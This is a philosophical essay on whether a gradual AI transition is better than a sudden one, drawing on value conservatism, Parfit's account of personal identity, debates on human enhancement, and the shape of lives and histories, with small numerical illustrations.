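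Bader gives a more general reason to expect this result. Cohen held that future things can deserve the same respect as present ones. If y will replace x whatever we do, then both are part of history, and the bias applies equally to each. Bader concludes that the bias would then give us no reason to regret the exchange. Someone choosing between the two histories is in almost the same position, because both histories contain the old practices and the new ones and differ only in timing.

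Bader adds that it isn't clear what Cohen would say about timing. Cherishing the old thing may mean putting off its end for as long as possible. Or that may be unfair to the thing that comes next, and we should be indifferent about when the change happens. Neither answer favors small steps. A conservative who wanted to put off the end would do best to keep everything until the last day of year 40 and then let the whole change happen.

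The gradual history may contain more losses than the leap history. If the courts adapt to AI in four stages of ten years each, the arrangements of the second and third stages last long enough for judges and lawyers to grow fond of them, and are then replaced too. The leap history has no intermediate courts to lose. On Nebel's view, if a court is the kind of thing that has a good of its own, we have reason to regret the end of each of these courts, but no matching reason to create them for their own sake.

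Small steps also do badly under Bader's formula. To put numbers on a case he describes, suppose x is worth 100, y is worth 108 and z is worth 115, and whichever of them exists gets an extra weight of 10. We should replace x with z, a gain of 15, but not with y, a gain of only 8. If somebody mistakenly picks y, we should then keep it, because moving on to z would gain only 7. In a long transition, a single leap worth 40 points would exceed the extra weight, but none of ten steps worth 4 points each would. Somebody who applied the bias at every stage would therefore approve the leap and block the gradual route to the same place.

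Something has gone wrong here, and I think most conservatives would see quickly what it is.

The formula applies to replacing one thing with another, and most small steps don't replace anything. All Souls, for example, still existed after it bought its first typewriter. If a thing survives each small step, the bias doesn't count against taking those steps, and the case for gradual change depends on what counts as survival.

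### Surviving through change

Colleges, languages and traditions can change a great deal without losing their identity. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu call such changes organic, and they use All Souls College to ask which changes qualify. The college kept its identity when it moved from quills to typewriters and then to computers, and it could also add a new quad in the old style. But turning the chapel into a gym or putting up a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would threaten its identity.

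Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu conclude that a change can be organic without being gradual, and vice versa. Workers could install electricity at All Souls unobtrusively in a week without harming what the college is. The glass tower would be just as out of place if it were built very slowly. Whether a change is organic seems to depend on continuity of form and function, and on whether the change breaks people's sense of a shared history with the thing. But they leave open the possibility that some radical changes cannot be organic if they happen quickly.

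Languages are probably the best examples of this. English speakers today cannot read the English of a thousand years ago without studying it, yet every generation could talk to its parents. Suppose instead that everybody in England had gone to bed one night in the year 1000 speaking Old English and woken up speaking today's English. Their language would have died that night, and a different one would have replaced it. Both histories lead to the same words and grammar, but English survives only in the gradual one.

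The survival of a language consists in people learning it from others, altering it a little and passing it on. Gradualness is part of that process, so no faster method could have produced the same survival of English, even in principle. If it is good in itself that English survived, then gradualness has constitutive value here. This is the strongest support for gradual change that conservatism about value can provide, and it has several limits.

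Gradualness matters only when a change is deep enough to threaten the survival of the thing being changed. Turkey replaced the Arabic script with a Latin one within months in 1928, and Turkish survived. Gradualness also matters only for things that last by being passed on, as languages are. If a sculptor turned *David* into *Eve* by removing one chip a week, *David* would still be gone at the end.

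Even among things that are handed on, an unbroken chain of small steps isn't always enough. Suppose All Souls became a record label over forty years, with no single year in which anything dramatic happened. Many people would say that the college no longer existed. And if it had kept its central form and function through the forty years, it might well have survived a quick change to the same end, as it would survive a week of electricians. For a college, then, gradualness decides the matter only in a fairly narrow range of cases. It counts for much more with a language, because descent from earlier speakers is nearly all that makes it the same language. (People, and humankind as a whole, may persist more like languages or more like statues, which is a question of its own.)

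The right pace also differs from one thing to another. Card players can revise a game's rules several times in an evening and still be playing a version of the same game. A college may need time for new fellows to learn its habits from old ones, and a language needs generations. So even a conservative who accepts all this cannot recommend a single speed for the AI transition. The relevant speed is how fast each practice changes among the people who carry it on.

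Cruel practices suggest that gradualness has no final value of its own beyond its part in survival. Suppose a system of debt bondage could either end tomorrow or soften a little each year until it disappeared in forty years. The slow ending is worse because people suffer for longer, but even if the total suffering were equal, it is hard to see anything good about the system declining gradually. Nebel similarly says that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but we have no reason to want them to go well. Gradualness seems to matter here only when the thing that survives is worth having.

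### When keeping things requires speed

Conservatives about value sometimes have reason to want new technology, and to want it soon. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu make this point about human enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic technologies to improve people beyond what health requires. Cohen thought his conservatism about value counted against enhancement. But aging destroys much that people value, including their memory, hearing and strength, and a drug that prevented this would preserve what already exists. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also imagine a man, Charles, whose marriage is failing because of his pathological envy. Therapy hasn't helped, so he takes a drug that reduces the envy. He gives up one existing feature of himself to keep a marriage he values far more.

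In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher argues that people usually assess enhancement as if everything else would stay the same, when AI and automation already threaten three things that people now value. They may take away work, which gives people mastery and a place in a community as well as an income. They may leave citizens unable to understand or take part in decisions that affect them. Danaher's example is a facial recognition system at the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles that looked for false identities and automatically sent out letters canceling driver's licenses. AI and automation may also deprive people of achievement, since a person achieves little when a machine does the work.

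He therefore thinks that conservatives should prioritize enhancement, which might let people keep up. A hospital could buy robotic surgeons, for example, or give its human surgeons drugs that steady their hands and improve their concentration. The robots might be good for patients, but a surgeon who had spent a lifetime mastering the skill would lose much of what gave that life meaning.

One objection is that conservatives should resist both automation and enhancement. Danaher admits that this would probably be ideal from their point of view, but he doubts that it is feasible, because automation is so deeply built into the economy and everyday life. Another objection is that automation is advancing much faster than enhancement, so enhancement may come too late. He replies that if the danger is that great, conservatives should be even more committed to enhancement. This is a good reply only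 if extra effort would bring enhancement soon enough to make a real difference.

A similar argument could support rapid progress in AI. Conservatism would favor slowness most clearly if the present would otherwise stay as it is, but many valuable things are already disappearing. People with dementia are losing their memories, and some languages have only a few elderly speakers left. Suppose a country loses 2 percent of its remaining dialects each year, and advanced AI will eventually make it easy for communities to keep them in use. About 82 percent of the dialects will remain if that help arrives in ten years, but only about 55 percent if it arrives in thirty.

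The argument applies to some uses of AI better than others. Danaher counts AI among the threats to what people value, so a conservative might want fast progress in medicine and in teaching endangered languages, but slow progress in the automation of work and government. If progress in these areas can't be separated, the conservative has to compare the losses from each path. In the example, the faster path saves 27 percent of the dialects, and it is worth taking unless its speed would destroy something that matters more.

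## Does gradual change keep people and humankind continuous with what they were?

A sudden transition might destroy dialects and choirs, and it might also keep people from surviving as themselves. If AI changed people's minds as well as their surroundings, a person could change so much overnight that, in effect, somebody else would wake up in the morning. Nobody would have died in the ordinary sense, and the new person might be very happy. But if the original person would have survived a slower change, no guarantee about the final state could make up for their loss.

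A language can survive enormous changes if they come gradually, but a statue that a sculptor reshapes into a different statue does not survive, however slowly he works. To tell which a person is more like, we need an account of what it takes for a person to survive. The British philosopher Derek Parfit developed a very influential one in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### Connectedness and continuity

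Parfit's account starts with direct links between a person at one time and a person at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief, desire or character trait. Psychological connectedness is the holding of these links. It comes in degrees, since there may be several thousand links between today and yesterday, or only one. Parfit calls it strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold, every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. He thought nobody could define exactly how many are enough, but that half would do. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, treats half as the minimum, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

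Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Parfit had few memories of any particular day twenty years earlier, so he was not strongly connected to his younger self. He was still continuous with him, because strong connectedness held from each day to the next. He was also the same person, which is why Parfit's psychological account of identity uses continuity. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Continuity also carries over from one link to the next, but strong connectedness doesn't. Parfit (1973) had earlier said that identity over time is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and that "in its nature it has degrees".

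### Twenty-two steps and one leap

Suppose Anna and Ben each start with a thousand direct links between one day and the next. Anna changes in 22 steps, one a day, and each step keeps 90 percent of the remaining links with her original self. She has 900 after the first step, 810 after the second and about 98 after the last, because 0.9 to the power 22 is roughly 0.1. Ben goes to bed as usual and wakes up with only 100. (They both acquire new memories and habits too, but those don't link them with their original selves.)

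Anna keeps far more than half of the links at each step, so the chain from the first day to the last is unbroken. Ben keeps far fewer than half overnight, so his chain breaks. On Parfit's psychological account, Anna survives and Ben doesn't, even though both have lost nine-tenths of their links to their original selves. If they began alike and changed in the same direction, it might be hard to tell them apart afterward.

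So any reason to prefer Anna's route has to be the chain itself, since that route doesn't preserve more of her. Gradualness therefore matters to a person's survival only if continuity matters apart from connectedness.

Change can also be rapid without breaking the chain. Parfit counts links from one day to the next, so a person could keep only 56 percent of them each day and still have continuity, even though only about 10 percent would remain after four days.

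| Route | Links kept at each step | Links left at the end | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 steps in 22 days | 90% | about 10% | holds |
| 4 steps in 4 days | 56% | about 10% | holds |
| 1 leap overnight | 10% | 10% | fails |

A four-day transition and a forty-year one both pass this test, so anyone who thinks decades would be better than a week needs another reason.

### Does the chain matter?

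Most people would much rather change than cease to exist. Parfit remarks that he might expect not to be the same person after he marries, but that this would not mean marriage had killed him. We mainly care whether anyone alive later will be us. If Ben's night ended his existence, it was worse for him than any amount of change was for Anna.

People also seem to value continuity when connectedness has faded. The philosopher Walter Glannon has argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because memories and plans could not span that long and the person at the end would not be the one who had wanted to live so long. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, replies that by the same reasoning it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember what being a small child was like and small children have no plans for the coming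 decades. Bostrom thinks it can be better to survive and develop than to die, even if the connections eventually weaken.

However, Bostrom is comparing a long life with an early death. In Ben's case somebody does wake up, with as many of Ben's memories and plans as Anna has kept of hers by the end. Bostrom's reply doesn't show whether that life is worth less to Ben because the change happened all at once.

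Korsgaard's work suggests one reason why gradual change might keep a person continuous with who they were. Suikkanen lists her among the critics who think that something other than Parfit's relations, such as agency, can hold a person together. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, she argues that we have practical grounds for thinking of ourselves as unified agents. People have conflicting desires but can act in only one way at a time, so they have to settle the conflict. This idea extends naturally to people who change over time. Anna, who changes gradually, wakes each morning with plans that are mostly her own, revises a few and carries on, so by the end she has helped shape everything she has become. Ben, who changes all at once, wakes up with plans from somebody whose aims he mostly doesn't share. But this counts in favor of small steps only if Anna can choose them. If surgeons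 altered her by 10 percent each night without asking, she would have no more say in the result than Ben.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne took the opposite view, that continuity of this kind surely has no value in itself. Parfit (1982) replied that without connections of memory and intention we could not act, plan, or even think. That is true, but most acting and planning needs these connections only over fairly short periods. Ben can act and plan before his leap and again after it. He loses only what the leap interrupts, and with some warning he could finish much of that first.

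Parfit considered connectedness more important than continuity, "both in theory and in practice". One reason to agree with him is that the chain depends on an arbitrary threshold. Compare a woman who keeps 49 percent of her links in one night with another who keeps 70 percent on each of two nights, which also leaves 49 percent. If half is the minimum for each night, the first woman ceases to exist and the second survives. Spreading the same loss over two nights cannot plausibly make the difference between life and death. Parfit similarly argues that a sharp line drawn arbitrarily, just to get a definite answer, can't justify a claim about what matters.

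A chain can also stay unbroken when nothing of the original person is left. Parfit imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace some of his cells with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. After the smallest operation, he enjoys acting and has a few apparent memories of her life. After the largest, nothing of him is left, and the person who wakes up is a replica of Garbo. Parfit meant these operations as alternatives, and he used them to argue that in the middle cases there may be no answer to whether he has survived. If the surgeons instead worked through the whole range on one patient, replacing a few cells each night, he would wake every morning remembering the previous day and with nearly all of yesterday's traits. The chain would never break, yet he would end up as Garbo, and few people would see the unbroken chain as a reason to agree to the operations.

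Someone who cares only about connectedness might even choose the leap. Anna keeps an average of about 37 percent of the links with her original self over her 22 days, because the largest losses come first. If Ben stays unchanged for eleven days and then leaps, his average is 55 percent.

Continuity probably matters most when much connectedness survives with it, because it then preserves someone recognizable. It seems to be worth little when almost no connectedness is left.

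### Agar on losing what we care about

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who has defended moderate enhancement, opposes radical enhancement. Davies's *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* explains that Agar thinks people with radically greater mental powers would stop caring about much that they care about now. He illustrates this with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with "pod people", who have no emotions and mainly want to convert everybody else. The pod people are satisfied, and Agar doesn't claim that their lives are objectively bad. But he thinks a human being would be making a mistake to become one, even knowing that they would be glad afterward.

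Relationships are a more ordinary example. If a woman radically enhances her mind and her husband doesn't, the interests they shared may become too simple for her, and they may end up like an adult and a child. If both enhance, Agar expects their interests to diverge. She might find a better relationship with someone new, but she would have lost the one she valued. Agar adds that her strong interest in keeping her past memories and values would also weaken after the change.

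Davies accepts part of this. He thinks Agar's argument works better if it concerns what matters to a particular person rather than what is typical of human beings. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though she would still be human. And someone who dislikes who they are may welcome a radical change. Davies also thinks Agar is too pessimistic about couples. A music lover who outgrows Bach will probably still love music, and people of very different abilities can enjoy food, travel and conversation together. He concludes that Agar has found a real reason against radical cognitive enhancement, but that large enough benefits can outweigh it, and radical enhancements by definition have large benefits.

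An anonymous reviewer of Davies's paper suggested that the trouble in Agar's examples may be that the change is sudden, since we don't regret it in the same way when two lovers drift apart over several years. Davies replies that whether a change is sudden or gradual is a separate matter from whether it is radical or moderate. He describes a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics and drift apart over the years, until they keep up their marriage only for the voters. No single change was sudden, and they don't regret how things turned out, because they now see their early love as naive. Yet if they had foreseen all this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist it. The couple are in Anna's position, and changing gradually doesn't make up for what they lost.

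But Davies does see one advantage in gradual change, which is that it lets partners influence each other's development. After a sudden change, two people might find that they suited each other perfectly, but neither would have helped to make the other that way. If that mutual influence is part of what people value in a marriage, then gradualness has constitutive value here, because sudden change leaves no time for it. Having time doesn't guarantee this influence, though. Davies's politicians had years, but a couple still have to use the time they have.

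Another of Agar's arguments counts against long transitions. He thinks growing up is "a bit tragic" because children stop caring about things that once meant a great deal to them, but that adulthood makes up for it by giving people a long period of fairly stable values. Somebody who kept enhancing their mind would never reach such a period. Davies answers with an imaginary beach that gets slightly better the farther one walks. A group that always went on to the next stretch would never sit down and enjoy it, but most people could decide at some point that they had gone far enough. In the gradual forty-year history, however, people keep changing throughout. If their values changed with everything else, they would have no settled period in those forty years, while people in the leap history would have twenty stable years before the leap and twenty after.

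All of this assumes that the transition changes what people value, but it may only change their circumstances. Davies's discussion of aging shows why the difference matters. Agar fears that people who had stopped aging would hardly dare to go to the cinema, because they would lose centuries of life if the roof fell on them. Davies doubts that they would be so cautious. Even if they were, he says, they would love their partners as much as before and still want to see them, though they would be afraid of the trip. Similarly, if AI transformed the economy in a month without altering people's psychology, they would keep all their memories, attachments and intentions, though they might be unable to carry out many of the intentions. Bostrom mentions a man on death row who has one day to live and receives a pardon that gives him forty more years. He may be stunned, but he continues to exist even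 though his expected remaining life is suddenly 14,610 times as long.

New circumstances would eventually change people too, but a leap in technology could change them gradually. Davies notes that even a radical change in someone's abilities might take time to affect their preferences and their sense of who they are.

### As gradual as growing up

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) presents radical change as something to hope for. He writes in the voice of the reader's possible future self, who lives in bliss, has read all our libraries "in the blink of an eye" and begs the reader to help bring this future about. The future self promises that "at no point will you have to jettison yourself over a precipice" and says that the transformation, though profound, can be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult.

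Bostrom claims that the change can be gradual, but not that gradualness makes it better. The future self he imagines seems to want the change soon, since it describes guilt in Utopia as knowing that people could have created Utopia sooner.

Bostrom's essay on becoming posthuman includes gradualness among seven conditions that would make the case for a person's survival strongest when her mind or emotions change radically. By a posthuman, he means a being whose health, intellect or emotional capacities go far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. The change would add capacities without sacrificing old ones, and it would happen gradually over a long period. She would freely choose each step. She would still be able to use her old capacities from time to time, and she would keep her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships. Finally, the change would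 fit her own understanding of her life. Bostrom thinks she might survive well enough even if some of these conditions failed.

Most of the conditions concern what she keeps, which is a matter of connectedness. If she keeps that much, it isn't clear what gradualness adds, and Bostrom's own examples suggest that gradualness is neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. He imagines a scientist treating his cells one night while he sleeps, so that he never ages again. He might worry that the treatment would go wrong, but not that he wouldn't wake up if it succeeded. He also imagines turning an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, into the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs would lose his memories, goals and whole personality, and Bostrom doubts that he would survive, however gradual the process.

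Bostrom relies more heavily on the comparison with growing up. He argues that if a standard of identity is so strict that nobody could become posthuman and remain the same, then no child could grow up and remain the same, yet we don't think it is bad for a child to grow up. He adds that we should not hold technological change to a stricter standard than migration, a new career or a religious conversion. Some conversions are sudden, so that example supports a leap at least as well as it supports gradual change.

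The comparison leaves out some of what makes growing up bearable. A child grows up among adults who have already been through it and who stay much the same while the child changes. A transition that transformed everybody at once would have no such people. Children also have fewer settled commitments to lose than adults do.

The cause of a change may matter more than its speed. On the narrowest version of Parfit's psychological account, a person's character can change radically without breaking continuity if the change is deliberate or comes naturally with age or experience. But continuity breaks if someone causes a radical, unwanted change by tampering with the person's brain. A slow change that a person never wanted could therefore threaten their survival more than a quick one they chose.

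### From one person to humankind

Humankind has no single mind whose memories could link one century with the next, but Parfit's account of groups suggests how to think about its survival. He says that a nation's existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. He also imagines a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Unless the old rules cover the case, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even if we know everything that happened. It may also be pointless to ask whether the population after an AI transition would still be "humankind". We can instead ask which links would hold between people before the transition and people after it.

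Many of these links are things older people pass on to younger ones, such as languages, skills, stories and beliefs. If each generation keeps 90 percent of what its parents had, about 10 percent remains after 22 generations, as it did after Anna's 22 steps. At 27 years per generation, that takes about 600 years. Nobody can measure such a percentage, but people today share little of the daily life of 1430, and few of them consider this a catastrophe. Humankind seems able to lose far more of its original character than a person can and still count as having survived, so for humankind continuity may matter more than connectedness.

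I suspect this is largely because nobody had to live through the whole change. A farmer born in 1430 could keep most of his beliefs and habits until he died. His daughter could keep most of hers, which differed a little from his. Over six centuries, the culture became almost unrecognizable without anyone having to change radically. When the same amount of change happens within one lifetime, new generations can't do most of the changing. Either living people change radically, with the losses Agar describes, or they stay as they are in a world that no longer suits them.

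A leap also leaves the old with less to teach the young. If 90 percent carries over from each generation to the next, a grandmother and her grandchild have 81 percent in common, and most of what she knows about earning a living or settling a quarrel is still useful. After a leap that keeps 10 percent, most of her advice is about a world that no longer exists. Her grandchildren may still love her, but they will learn how to live from each other or from AI systems. Agar has something like this in mind when he speaks fairly approvingly of moving more slowly toward radical enhancement, which would let us go on relating to "our former selves, our children, and our fellow citizens".

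As with the survival of a language, people value the handing on itself, which sudden change could not provide, as well as what is handed on. But gradual change doesn't protect what they hand on. The same 90 percent disappears whether change is gradual or sudden, and our descendants may end up with values we would find alien, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued.

A leap would also keep the earlier world in living memory. Slow change loses this, since nobody alive remembers 1430. Everyone who lived through a leap would know both ways of life at first hand, and for decades they could record, teach or even revive what they missed. If AI ended aging, they might be around for centuries. Bostrom's Utopia still has some "oldtimers" whose cheeks show traces of old suffering.

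If continuity between generations is valuable in itself, it supports a much slower transition than most advocates of a slow takeoff have in mind. A takeoff that lasts years or decades still fits within one lifetime. If a steady transition left 10 percent of the old way of life after forty years, children born 27 years after their parents would share about 21 percent of their parents' way of life. For each generation to keep half of what its parents had, the same change would have to take about ninety years.

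A change spread over forty years would still be easier on families than the same change in a month. People born a year apart would share about 94 percent, so older siblings, cousins and neighbors could help parents and children understand each other. After a one-month change, hardly anyone would be in between to help.

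## Is something lost if the stages in between are skipped?

People might lose something in a sudden transition even if it left their minds and families intact. A transition spread over forty years would include jobs, inventions, arguments and habits that belong to neither the old world nor the new one, and nobody would ever have them if the change were sudden. Someone might think a history without those stages is worse, even if it ends in the same place.

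### Value as an area

On the simplest way of evaluating a history, skipping stages matters only if it lowers the total. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws a curve whose height at each moment, v(t), is the value that humanity achieves at that moment. If humanity's future lasts until time τ, its total value is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

The height can reflect equality, knowledge, art or the state of the environment as well as happiness. But Ord needs to assume that it makes sense to add amounts of value together, and that each contribution belongs to a particular time.

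Suppose the level of value rises steadily from 1 to 10 over ten years in one history, and in another stays at 1 for five years and then leaps to 10 for the other five. Because the leap comes at the halfway point, both histories have the same total, 55 (10 × 5.5 and 5 × 1 + 5 × 10), as with the two forty-year histories. The additive view, on which a history is worth the sum of its moments, ranks them as equal.

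When Ord models a small advance in humanity's progress, he lets the curve jump to its new level. He presumes the real climb would be continuous, but he thinks the difference is too small to justify a more complicated model.

Anyone who still prefers the steady rise must think either that its shape adds value or that the curve leaves out something that comes with the shape. Ord mentions a richer picture, in which a civilization is a point in a space with many dimensions, such as technology, coordination and wisdom, and its history is the path the point takes. He notes that anyone who uses this picture has to decide whether to distinguish histories that follow the same path at different speeds or linger at different places along it. A leap may not follow the path at all, since it skips everything between the two ends.

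### The order of events in a life

In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman (1991) asks us to imagine two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in disaster and misery. Every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so both have the same sum of momentary well-being. Velleman thinks most people would still call the improving life better. He doesn't insist that they are right, but he thinks their view is reasonable, whereas treating a life's value as the sum of its moments rules that view out from the start.

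He also considers how we read biographies. After the first few chapters we know how well the childhood went, but we don't think it has set limits on how well or badly the life might turn out. If the value of a life were a running total, it would, because a happy childhood would put somebody fifteen years ahead and nothing later could take those years away.

Defenders of the additive view suspect that people who prefer the improving life are making a mistake, perhaps because they imagine, contrary to the example, that the joys and miseries of maturity are more intense than those of childhood. Velleman doubts this explanation, because people asked to explain their preference would probably just say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* gives a different explanation on behalf of hedonists, who think that only happiness makes a life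 good. In its example, Doris is happier than Sally from the midpoint of their lives onward, so people who pay most attention to the second half will overrate Doris's life as a whole.

A chapter that shares Velleman's title, *Well-Being and Time*, argues for measuring how well a life goes by adding the good and subtracting the bad, counting every period equally. On this view, the story that events form should matter only when it affects what people experience. It is also hard to say when the shape of a woman's life is good for her, whereas an illness is bad for her while she is ill. Some conclude that the shape can be good for her without being good at any particular time, and *When the Shape of a Life Matters* criticizes an argument for that conclusion.

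Even if Velleman is right to prefer a life that improves to one that declines, that preference doesn't help us choose between the steady rise and the leap, because both start at 1 and end at 10. To choose, we need to know why improvement is better. Dorsey (2015) asks this question about lives in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*.

The philosopher Michael Slote thought that good things count for more when they come late in life. His view favors the leap, because 50 of its 55 units of value come in the second half, compared with 38.75 for the steady rise. If each moment is weighted in proportion to the time since the start, the weighted average is 7.75 for the leap and 7 for the steady rise.

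Others think that a pattern of improvement is good in itself. Masny, in *The Shape of History*, attributes this view to Frances Kamm, among others. If this value depends on how far things improve, the two histories have it equally, because each gains nine points. The steady rise has more of it only if it depends on how much of the time things are improving.

Velleman's own explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. He discusses a politician who spends years out of power. If the politician finally wins an election, his victory is a reward for his struggles. If he wins the lottery and retires instead, the struggles led to nothing, even if he is just as well off from day to day. But the election gives him power overnight, and the suddenness doesn't make his victory any less of a reward. And if the lottery paid out in slowly rising monthly installments, his fortunes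 would improve gradually, but he would have done no more to earn them.

Velleman concludes that the value of a life cannot be calculated from how well it goes at each moment, even by a formula that takes account of the order. If the same is true of histories, we cannot tell from the two curves which history is better. A cure for dementia that arrived overnight, after decades of human research, might make a better story than a steady flow of cures that machines found without human help.

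### Can a history have a good shape?

Velleman thinks a person has an interest in how their life goes as a whole, as well as in how each moment goes. Humankind doesn't seem to have interests of this kind, because it isn't a person. So a well-shaped history would have to be good for the individuals in it, or good without being good for anyone.

If it is good for people to see things improve during their lives, gradual change might benefit more of them. Everybody who lives for a few years during the steady rise sees improvement, whereas in the leap history, people who die before the leap or are born after it spend their whole lives at one level. The difference is modest over ten or forty years, since most people would live through the leap, but it would be large over three centuries, because most people in the leap history would never see any improvement.

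Masny considers the other possibility, that one history could be better than another without being better for anyone. He compares a history of improvement with a history of decline that contains the same periods of hardship and flourishing in the opposite order. Many people feel that a god choosing between them should pick improvement. Masny thinks they are usually right, but not because improvement is good in itself.

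Masny supports this with a scenario from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which people live like mayflies, each generation dying without trace before the next one hatches. He compares a history in which storms and earthquakes become rarer, so that each generation fares better than the last, with one in which they become more common and each generation fares worse. He finds the two equally good. In his other example, people have a rich shared culture that stays the same, and only their fruit and vegetables change, slowly becoming tastier or blander. Again he sees no reason to prefer improvement. He notes that Dorsey has raised a similar objection about the shape of a life.

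In both examples, a leap would work just as well as gradual change. Suppose storms either became slightly rarer with every generation of mayfly people or continued unchanged for half of history and then stopped. If the total suffering were the same, it is hard to see why the gradual version would be better. When the stages are unrelated, passing through them one by one seems to add nothing.

Masny thinks the shape of a history matters only if it is connected to handing on and sustaining valuable parts of human culture, such as traditions, works of art and shared projects, though he admits that not everyone will share his intuitions. His view gives us a reason to avoid a leap only if the leap would stop one generation from passing these things on to the next.

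### A life that keeps getting better

One argument that does favor the steady rise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. In his essays on *Fun Theory*, he studies how to design a future society that people would enjoy. One of these essays, *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009), is advice for authors who want to imagine such a society, and one of its laws is that any individual's life should get better and better over time. The leap history breaks this law for nearly the whole ten years, because life improves only at one moment.

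Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* (2009) explains that a single improvement might not be enough because people get used to things. After a month, a new sports car no longer seems so wonderful. He cites early studies in which lottery winners were, within a few years or even months, not significantly happier than the average person. We could try to remove this tendency from the human mind, but he worries that doing so would come close to tampering with boredom. He therefore asks whether life could improve faster than we get used to it.

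People get used to improvements, so a series of small ones, each bringing fresh pleasure, may please them more than a single large one. Whether it does depends on how much more pleasure a large improvement brings than a small one. Suppose each improvement pleases people for a year before they take it for granted. If the pleasure is proportional to the size of the improvement, one improvement of 9 points brings as much as nine improvements of 1 point. If it grows only with the square root of the size, the large improvement brings 3 units of pleasure and the nine small ones bring 9 in total.

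Steps can also be too small to notice. Yudkowsky mentions Weber's law, that people notice a difference only if it is a large enough fraction of what was there before. In the steady rise, life improves by 90 percent in the first year but by only about 10 percent in the last.

The additive view can account for this extra pleasure. If small steps make people happier, the level of value is higher while they last, so the area under the steady rise is greater than 55. The steady rise would then be better because it contained more happiness, and its shape would matter only because it caused that happiness.

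Yudkowsky also asks how long improvement could last. Suppose the value of a life can grow only as fast as the cube of the size of the mind that lives it, and people demand 2 percent more each year. A mind ten times as large can have a life a thousand times as good. At 2 percent a year, it takes about 350 years for anything to grow a thousandfold, so the mind has to become ten times larger every 350 years. There are only around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, which allows 80 of these tenfold increases. Since 80 × 350 = 28,000, the improvement has to stop after about 28,000 years. The same method gives these figures for other rates:

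| Improvement per year | Years for the mind to grow tenfold | Years until it needs 10⁸⁰ atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 6,900 | about 553,000 |
| 1% | about 690 | about 56,000 |
| 2% | about 350 | about 28,000 |
| 10% | about 72 | about 5,800 |

These totals are somewhat too high because the calculation starts from a mind made of one atom. Starting from a human brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ atoms, takes about a third off each figure and leaves about 19,000 years at 2 percent. But people might be content if their minds grew by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. Yudkowsky thinks they could then continue for far longer, perhaps until the end of the universe.

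He wasn't discussing the speed of an AI transition, and his figures suggest that a leap would do little harm by his standard. At 2 percent a year, the rise from 1 to 10 takes about 116 years. People who leapt to 10 and then improved by 2 percent a year would use up those 116 years of improvement and still have almost 19,000 years of it ahead of them. The steady rise uses up the same amount in ten years.

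The leap would matter much more if life could never get better than 10. But then the steady rise would also run out of improvements within ten years, so anyone who wanted life to keep getting better would need a far slower transition.

### What the missing stages contain

People who regret the skipped stages may think that those stages contain good things found nowhere else. Or they may think that passing through the stages in order is good, whatever the stages contain. Both claims can lead someone to oppose a leap, but the arguments for them are very different.

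The claim about contents is plausible, at least for some stages. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) discusses which activities different kinds of minds can do without getting bored. A small child can enjoy tic-tac-toe until she realizes that neither player ever has to lose, but she may not be ready for chess. Similarly, there may be games, problems and kinds of music that are too difficult for us and too easy for minds far beyond ours. Yudkowsky thinks that people who become smarter get bored faster but can also take on challenges they couldn't understand before. If everyone's mind jumped from the human level to a much higher one, nobody would ever enjoy the things that suit only the minds in between.

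Computer chess offers an example. For some years after computers could beat the best human players, a person working with a computer seems to have been able to beat a computer playing alone. This gave players a new kind of game, until programs became so strong that a human partner had little to add. If chess programs had gone from mediocre to unbeatable overnight, nobody would have played that game while the human partner still made a difference.

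People could recover some of these goods after a leap. They could set up a town that used only the AI of an earlier stage, much as hobbyists run steam railways. But they could not recover the pleasure of finding things out. Yudkowsky says that it doesn't always help people to tell them truths they haven't yet worked out for themselves. If physicists woke up one morning to find every question in physics answered, they would have lost their chance to answer any of them. A gradual transition might preserve that chance, though only if the AI systems along the way left some of the discoveries to people. (Yudkowsky's essay "Free to Optimize" is about a related wish, that people should make their own destinies.)

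Other stages contain little that anyone would miss. Many African villages got mobile phones without having had landlines, and hardly anybody thinks they missed out. The crowded factory towns of the early industrial revolution were a stage between farming villages and modern cities, and a country would have been lucky to skip them. An AI transition might likewise include a decade in which machines have taken many people's jobs but nobody has yet worked out how to replace their wages.

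A stage doesn't become valuable just because it leads to something good. Velleman, writing about means and ends in general, argues that if the value of a means were additional to the value of its end, we ought to pursue everything by the most roundabout route possible.

Someone might also value variety, and prefer a history with ten kinds of life to one with two. Ord's area leaves this out, because whether one period adds variety depends on what the others are like. But valuing variety is different from valuing the order of the stages, since a history with the same ten kinds of life in another order would be just as varied.

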